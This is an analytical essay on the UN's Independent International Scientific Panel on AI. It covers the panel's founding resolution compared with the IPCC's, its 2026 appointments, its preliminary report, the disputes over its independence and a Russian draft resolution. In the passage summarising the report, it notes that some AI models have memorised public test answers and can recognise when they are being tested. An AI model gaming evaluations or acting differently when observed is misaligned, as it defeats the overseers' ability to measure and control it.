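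The IPCC could also rely on its parent agencies for staff and a secretariat. For the AI Panel, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find support in the existing UN system, and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Donors must make their contributions public. The zero draft named the UN's digital technologies office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO to provide the secretariat, but later drafts left out the names. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for AI work, and that governments preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies rather than hand the secretariat to the digital technologies office.

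The change of wording had little effect. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the digital technologies office coordinates the secretariat, which includes people from the other two bodies named in the zero draft. The UN says the secretariat supports the panel but does not direct its scientific work or review or approve its findings.

#### Governments and individuals

IPCC member governments can vote on the panel's budget, object to a sentence in a summary and help choose its leaders. Under resolution 79/325, governments can nominate candidates for the AI Panel, appoint its members through the Assembly and express views at the briefings. The final text no longer calls the Secretary-General's list "closed", but the list still has one name per seat. The Assembly could presumably refuse to appoint the people on it, but the resolution has no procedure for replacing them.

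After the appointments, the panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. At the briefings, the co-chairs hear governments' views but have no duty to act on them.

#### Advice and treaties

The Assembly asked for more ambitious advice from the IPCC in 1988, including recommendations on a possible treaty. The AI Panel may report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish shorter thematic briefs, but it may not prescribe policy. The drafters of the 2025 resolution thus followed the IPCC's later practice of not prescribing policy rather than the Assembly's 1988 request.

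They also narrowed the panel's scientific work. The elements paper had included early warnings about fast-moving technologies and "targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. The resolution includes neither and limits the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research, much as the ICC had asked. The UN's *FAQ* still calls the panel an early-warning system, but the panel can base its warnings only on research that others have already published.

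Governments kept any negotiation over AI rules for themselves, and the wording on it became weaker during drafting. Under the fourth revision, they were to negotiate a "declaration" on priorities for international AI governance. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". The panel has no assigned role in drafting these, although its yearly report to the Dialogue could influence them.

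The yearly report is the clearest departure from the climate precedent. In 1988 the Assembly asked for one review and set no schedule for later ones, and the IPCC itself chose the long intervals between its assessments. For AI, the Assembly fixed the interval before the panel had any members. Oweke points out that the IPCC's slower pace allows extensive review of drafts. A panel that publishes every year must either review less or start with a narrower set of questions.

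#### Adoption and review

The Second Committee negotiated Malta's draft in three weeks. The 2025 talks took eight months and were held outside the Assembly's main committees. The President of the General Assembly then submitted the draft directly to the plenary, so unlike Malta's, it had no national sponsors. Skipping the committee stage does not give the 2025 resolution greater legal force, because every member state sits in both the Second Committee and the plenary.

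The consensus of 2025 had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the AI Panel's members. According to the United Nations, the United States registered its "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and asked for a recorded vote.

States that dislike the panel will have another chance to oppose it at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and includes a review of the Global Digital Compact. Early drafts said that the panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" then. The adopted text says that the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the "continuation" of their terms of reference. The resolution has no expiry date, so the natural reading is that the panel continues if the Assembly does nothing. The change still gives opponents an opening, because a decision on continuation puts the panel's future in question, which a review need not do. The Assembly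 also arranged to return to climate change a year after resolution 43/53, but only WMO and UNEP could have closed the IPCC.

### Who writes the working rules

Neither resolution has detailed rules for producing a report. This mattered less in 1988 because the IPCC had a plenary of governments that could write such rules, and it did so over the following years. Resolution 79/325 covers conflicts of interest, the election of chairs and the right to form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It does not specify how the panel should choose evidence, who should review its drafts or what happens when its members disagree.

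Oweke writes that the resolution has these gaps because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles and adopted a "vague resolution out of political expediency". He thinks the co-chairs and vice-chairs now have to write the rules as well as administer them. The resolution does not give them this job, so all 40 members could decide the rules together instead. Either way, the people who write the panel's reports also decide how to check them. Oweke adds that most of these people are unfamiliar with UN procedure and meet mainly online.

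The panel can adapt its methods to a yearly deadline without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree, and it can correct a bad rule quickly. But governments that dispute an IPCC finding have already approved the procedure that produced it, whereas the AI Panel will have to earn acceptance of its procedures by publishing its rules and following them.

### Closer precedents than the climate resolution

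In the preamble to resolution 79/325, the Assembly recalled the Pact for the Future and five resolutions from 2023 and 2024 on digital technology and AI. It did not mention resolution 43/53. The omission proves little by itself, since the Assembly tends to cite its earlier work on the same subject. But two other resolutions are better precedents for how the Assembly can create a scientific panel.

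The older resolution is 913 (X), *Effects of atomic radiation*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 3 December 1955. Tests of thermonuclear weapons had alarmed delegates, who wanted reliable information about the damage radiation could do. In a 2019 resolution with the same title, the Assembly confirmed that it had "established" the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in 1955. It has repeatedly asked the committee to continue its work.

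Like this committee, the AI Panel is a lasting scientific body that the Assembly created directly, but the two differ in membership. The UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955) shows that the atomic committee's seats belonged to states. Delegates had increased the number of seats from 11 to 15 to include more developing countries, and the members included the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Egypt. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), one delegation objected to a draft that referred to "one scientist" from each government and wanted the plural. Nobody in that exchange proposed that the scientists serve independently of their governments.

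The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/238, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), is the closer model for the AI Panel's independent membership. The Assembly decided to establish a panel of 21 scientists, serving in their personal capacity, to examine the effects of a nuclear war. The Secretary-General was to choose them after a public call, considering expertise, geography and gender, and member states could nominate candidates. The panel was to operate "free from political influence" and brief the Assembly on its progress. The AI resolution, adopted eight months later, contains nearly all of these provisions, but the Assembly itself appoints the AI Panel's members.

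The nuclear war panel, however, is temporary and is to produce one comprehensive report for the Assembly to consider in 2027. Unlike the AI Panel, it may commission new studies. Its subject is also military, the only area the AI Panel may not cover. The resolution creating it was also more contested. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. At the committee stage, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russia, France and the United Kingdom had voted against it and the United States had abstained. The Assembly can therefore create an independent scientific panel over the objections of nuclear powers, but it cannot make them cooperate.

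These two resolutions are precedents for most of what the Assembly did on AI in 2025. The first is a precedent for creating a permanent body of the Assembly's own, and the second for creating a panel of individuals chosen through an open call. Resolution 43/53 is the better precedent for asking a scientific panel for the elements of a treaty, which the Assembly chose not to do for AI.

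## The AI Panel's first year, 2026

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint the AI Panel's 40 members, who published a preliminary report on 1 July. No government had to approve the text. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who wanted to know how the members had reached their conclusions. In November, governments voted on a Russian draft resolution about the panel's work.

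### The vote on the members

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations, or about 65 for each seat. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States had two each, the most that resolution 79/325 allows.

The Assembly appointed everyone on the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian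 aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

This objection is weak as a legal argument. The panel has no power to regulate, and less than six months earlier the United States had let the Assembly create it without a vote. The objection matters more politically, because American companies build many of the systems the panel has to assess and hold much of the evidence about them.

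Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and repeated the group's demand for a fair share in shaping AI governance. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea. It called on the panel's members to uphold the panel's independence, which it said was essential to the panel's legitimacy. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and then to publish those procedures.

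Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, whose links with state institutions it saw as a possible conflict of interest. Mexico regretted that a single vote covered all 40 candidates. A government that objected to one candidate could not vote against that person without also withholding support from the other 39.

The panel kept its two American experts despite the American vote, because they serve in their personal capacity and do not need the US government's backing. For the same reason, the United States is not committed to anything they write.

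### The preliminary report

The members first met on 3 March and elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report ordered at the Bletchley summit, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. They first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That meeting lasted three days, and the members did the rest of their work in more than 60 online meetings.

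The AI Panel's members published their report 20 weeks after their appointment, while the IPCC took 21 months from its first session to its first assessment. This comparison makes the AI Panel look somewhat faster than it was, because the UN had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July and the members issued a preliminary one. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, in time for the second Global Dialogue that May. That would be about 14 months after the panel's first meeting, still faster than the IPCC.

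The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divided its findings into seven domains.

| Domain | Main finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting on its own, faster than methods for evaluating it are improving |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where local infrastructure and trained people exist |
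| Economic implications | Productivity gains need investment in skills and data, and nobody knows who will capture them |
| Security, systems and environment | AI agents widen the range of possible attacks, and energy and water use is growing |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Synthetic content makes falsehoods harder to detect and real evidence easier to deny |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Most of the world's 7,000 languages have poor support, and people use AI companions well ahead of the safety evidence |
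| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with measures of their real effects |

The members' central concern is what they call an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may have lost the chance to act. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. According to one study, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

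The report gives several reasons why measurement has not kept up. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that government experts receive. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can recognise when they are being tested. The members conclude that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems.

The members give almost as much attention to who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the staff to assess the most capable models. The members argue that access to AI tools does not close this gap, because a country that relies on foreign models has little say over their standards and safeguards.

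#### How the members handled disagreement

The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in full. They point out where studies conflict. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. Economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation.

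A separate chapter lists seven areas in which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include AI's overall effect on jobs, how much it could help non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether governance instruments work. Readers can therefore see where the research is thin or contradictory, but not where the 40 members disagreed or how they resolved those disagreements.

#### The military boundary

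The members had to decide for themselves what the military exclusion covered, and they read it fairly narrowly. They left out autonomous weapons and treated chemical and biological misuse as outside their mandate where it concerns the military domain. But they wrote at length about AI systems that find flaws in widely used software, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. They covered this ability as a matter of civilian security, although armed forces have an obvious interest in it.

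#### Presentation to governments

When Guterres launched the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), a less cautious message than the non-prescriptive panel could have given. The launch came five days before the first Global Dialogue, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, so delegations had little time to study the report. On the report's website, the UN offered the executive summary in its six official languages but the full text only in English and French.

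The members promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and said they were ready to take on new tasks set by member states. The resolution does not require this, so the panel has offered governments more influence over its agenda than they won in the 2025 negotiations.

### The dispute over independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had asked the public to trust its independence without showing how it protects that independence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say outsiders have too little information to judge whether the panel is independent. They do not accuse any company or government of controlling it.

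The first gap is in funding. The Assembly had told the UN to support the panel within existing resources, but the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without donors. It names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular piece of work.

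Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, according to the United Nations, but the report does not contain their declarations. The IPCC is a less demanding model here than its admirers might expect, because its authors disclose their interests in confidence to a standing committee. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues prefer that approach for the AI panel, several of whose members work for companies with a direct stake in its findings. Because publishing a conflict of interest does not remove it, they also want a committee that can make members withdraw from work in which they have an interest.

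The criticism of the panel's methods is well founded. The report gives the number of meetings but no rules for selecting evidence, choosing priorities or reaching decisions when members disagree. In February, the United Kingdom had asked the panel to publish almost exactly these procedures. The deadline of less than five months helps to explain the omission, but the panel could have published at least provisional rules with the report.

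Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel's members criticise companies for testing their own products and then rely on evidence from companies and groups close to them. The objection is partly fair, because the passage on software flaws draws on announcements by Anthropic, which built one of the models it describes. But the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, which the critics cite as another example, comes from METR, a non-profit research group. The panel also had few alternatives, because its mandate limits it to existing research and companies do much of the testing of their newest systems. It could still have told readers which findings rely on developers' own claims.

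The critics are less convincing when they say that the report emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk, reflecting the research interests of prominent members, and covers the harms of existing systems much more thinly. The members wrote at length about languages, children's safety, discrimination and unequal access. But the critics are right that the report does not explain how the members ranked these subjects.

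#### Pressure from governments

Tucker and colleagues use the IPCC to show how governments can threaten a panel's independence. In their view, the IPCC's most serious problem is that governments approve its summaries line by line. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments could filter the AI Panel's reports in a similar way, but the published material indicates fairly clearly that they could not. The members write that they had full discretion over the content, and the UN has ruled out reviewing or approving it. As UN "experts on mission", a status for people who do temporary work for the organisation, the members have also promised not to take instructions from any government.

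The secretariat is a subtler risk. The UN office that coordinates it has its own policy aims, which is why Tucker and colleagues call for a firewall. In the report, the panel's members call a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists, and suggest that a Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. They may well have reached these views by themselves, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to them on content. But both ideas would give the UN a larger role, and the members don't explain why they singled out either one.

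#### Review before and after publication

The IPCC sends its drafts to both experts and governments for review. The AI Panel, whose reports do not have government approval, could still adopt expert review alone. The July report describes no such review, and the Panel's members present the report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts later. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who heads the digital technologies office, nevertheless said at the launch that the realities it describes were now "independently verified", according to the United Nations. That is too strong, because the report is a summary by 40 people of other people's research.

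As a result, arguments over wording begin after publication. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition mentioned "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act describes systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The panel's definition includes neither term. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy it and overlook the companies responsible for what AI systems do.

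The rest of the report gives some protection against this. Salvaggio himself quotes a sentence in which the members identify design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, and they also write that developers engineer chatbots to be persuasive. Still, definitions often stay in use longer than the documents they come from. An outside reviewer could have raised the point while the members could still change the text.

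### Governments return to the panel

In the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, the Assembly's president said in closing remarks reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

They disagreed on what the Assembly should do next. In late November the Second Committee, which had adopted Malta's climate resolution without a vote in 1988, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reported 42 abstentions.

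The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It also supports the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to RAPSI, Russia wanted governments to review the first yearly cycle of both bodies. The text also covers technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the protection of languages and cultures. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said negotiators had removed the most contentious provisions after other countries complained about parallel negotiations, selective quotation from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary and too much emphasis on open-source technology.

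These changes did not satisfy the opponents. The United States said the draft still favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Chumakov suggested a different motive, saying that some states did not want the text to prioritise developing countries or express concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

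The result does not show that support for the panel has collapsed since February. Canada, Norway and Switzerland, which had joined the European statement welcoming the members' appointment, opposed the Russian draft, as did Japan, which helps to pay for the panel. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

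Voting was also normal for the committee, which took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved, including one on climate protection. The AI vote stands out because it was close, whereas a text on trade passed by 134 votes to 3 and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3.

The Russian draft matters to the panel because it raises the idea of governments regularly judging its work. A yearly resolution would give them another place, besides the briefings and the 2027 review, to praise, criticise or steer the panel, with a majority vote if they could not agree. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the draft would let governments edit the panel's reports or replace its members. It was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

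On 23 November, Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December, so a successor will have to pursue it. The talks the Assembly has arranged for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, are much more modest than his proposal.
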